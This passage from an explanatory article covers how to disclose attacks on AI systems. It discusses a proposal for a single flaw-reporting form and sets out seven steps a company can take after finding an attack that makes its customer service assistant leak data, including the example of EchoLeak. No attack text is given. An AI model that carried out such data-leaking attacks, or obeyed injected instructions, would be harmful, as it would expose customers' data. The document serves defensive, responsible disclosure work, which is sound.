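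Someone who finds an attack that works on many models has to report it many times. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

Longpre and colleagues propose a single form that produces one report for every affected maker, coordinator and incident database. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who receive such reports. As of July 2026, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and the researchers had not measured whether it sped up repairs. They warn that any central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their system does not store reports by default.

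Faster reporting would solve only part of the problem, because makers might still have no complete fix. They could, however, warn customers, close the routes that let data out, and add the attack to their training and tests.

### What to do after finding an attack

An organisation can decide most of this before testing begins, without the pressure of a live incident. The following steps use the customer service assistant as an example.

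1. **Protect the workflow and keep a record.** The company should first remove the access that makes the attack harmful, or switch the assistant off. It should save the full prompt, the model's output and every tool call, and restrict access to these files. The record should show the model's exact version and settings, the date, and how many attempts succeeded out of how many. Makers may not be able to reproduce the attack without these details.

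2. **Find out how far the attack reaches.** The testers can try it on a few other models through the company's own accounts, with invented customer records. They should check each service's terms first, and should not send the attack to another company's live assistant. Zhu and colleagues have argued for legal protection for good-faith research, but a tester should not assume that it exists. If the attack fails when the testers change one sentence, or works only with one unusual tool, fewer organisations need to hear about it.

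3. **Tell everyone who can repair part of the problem.** The maker of the assistant may be able to close the route that lets data out, while the maker of the model may be able to retrain it. These are often different companies. If the attack works on several models, each maker needs a report. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can help when there are many makers or when one does not reply. Before accepting a bounty, the company should read the rules on publication, since the payment may come with a duty to keep quiet.

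4. **Set a date for publication.** CERT/CC has traditionally published 45 days after first contacting the maker, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally allowed 90. Ninety days is a sensible starting point for a route that engineers can close, with more time if the maker is making real progress. Microsoft needed about four months to finish repairing EchoLeak, for example, and a strict limit would have exposed its customers before then. If the only remedy is retraining, the company should still set a date, because waiting for a complete repair could mean waiting forever.

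Delaying publication is also risky, because someone else may find the same attack. If the chance of that were, for illustration, 10% each month, the chance of it happening would be 27% within three months and 72% within a year. If there are signs that criminals already use the attack, the company should ask the makers to warn customers at once, and issue a short warning itself if they refuse.

5. **Remove what an attacker could use.** The published account should leave out the working text, any hidden characters or formatting, the names of internal tools, passwords and real customer data. It should keep the affected versions, the conditions the attack needs, its success rate and the steps that reduce the risk. The makers can receive the full text privately, as can researchers whom the company has checked. If the company wants to release examples for training, it can replace the goal of leaking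 data with a harmless one and test whether the examples are still useful.

A colleague who has not seen the attack should then try to rebuild it from the draft, using an LLM that does not refuse to help. If this takes only an afternoon, publishing the draft is almost the same as publishing the attack, and the company should remove more detail or wait longer before publishing.

6. **Give staff instructions they can follow.** The people who use the assistant need to know which features are off, what suspicious behaviour looks like, and whom to call if they see it. They don't need the text of the attack, and forwarding it around the company could set off other agents that read the mail. The security team does need the text, because it has to search old messages and logs for earlier attempts.

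7. **Tell customers what affects them.** If the logs show that the attack exposed someone's data, that person needs to know what leaked, when it happened and what to do about it, and the law may set a deadline for telling them. This doesn't depend on the agreed publication date, and a supplier's request for secrecy is not a reason to miss the deadline. If the testers used only invented records and the search of old messages finds nothing, there may be no need to notify individual customers. Companies that bought the same assistant are in a different position. They need to hear which access to remove as soon as removing it would protect them, even if the maker has not finished its repair.
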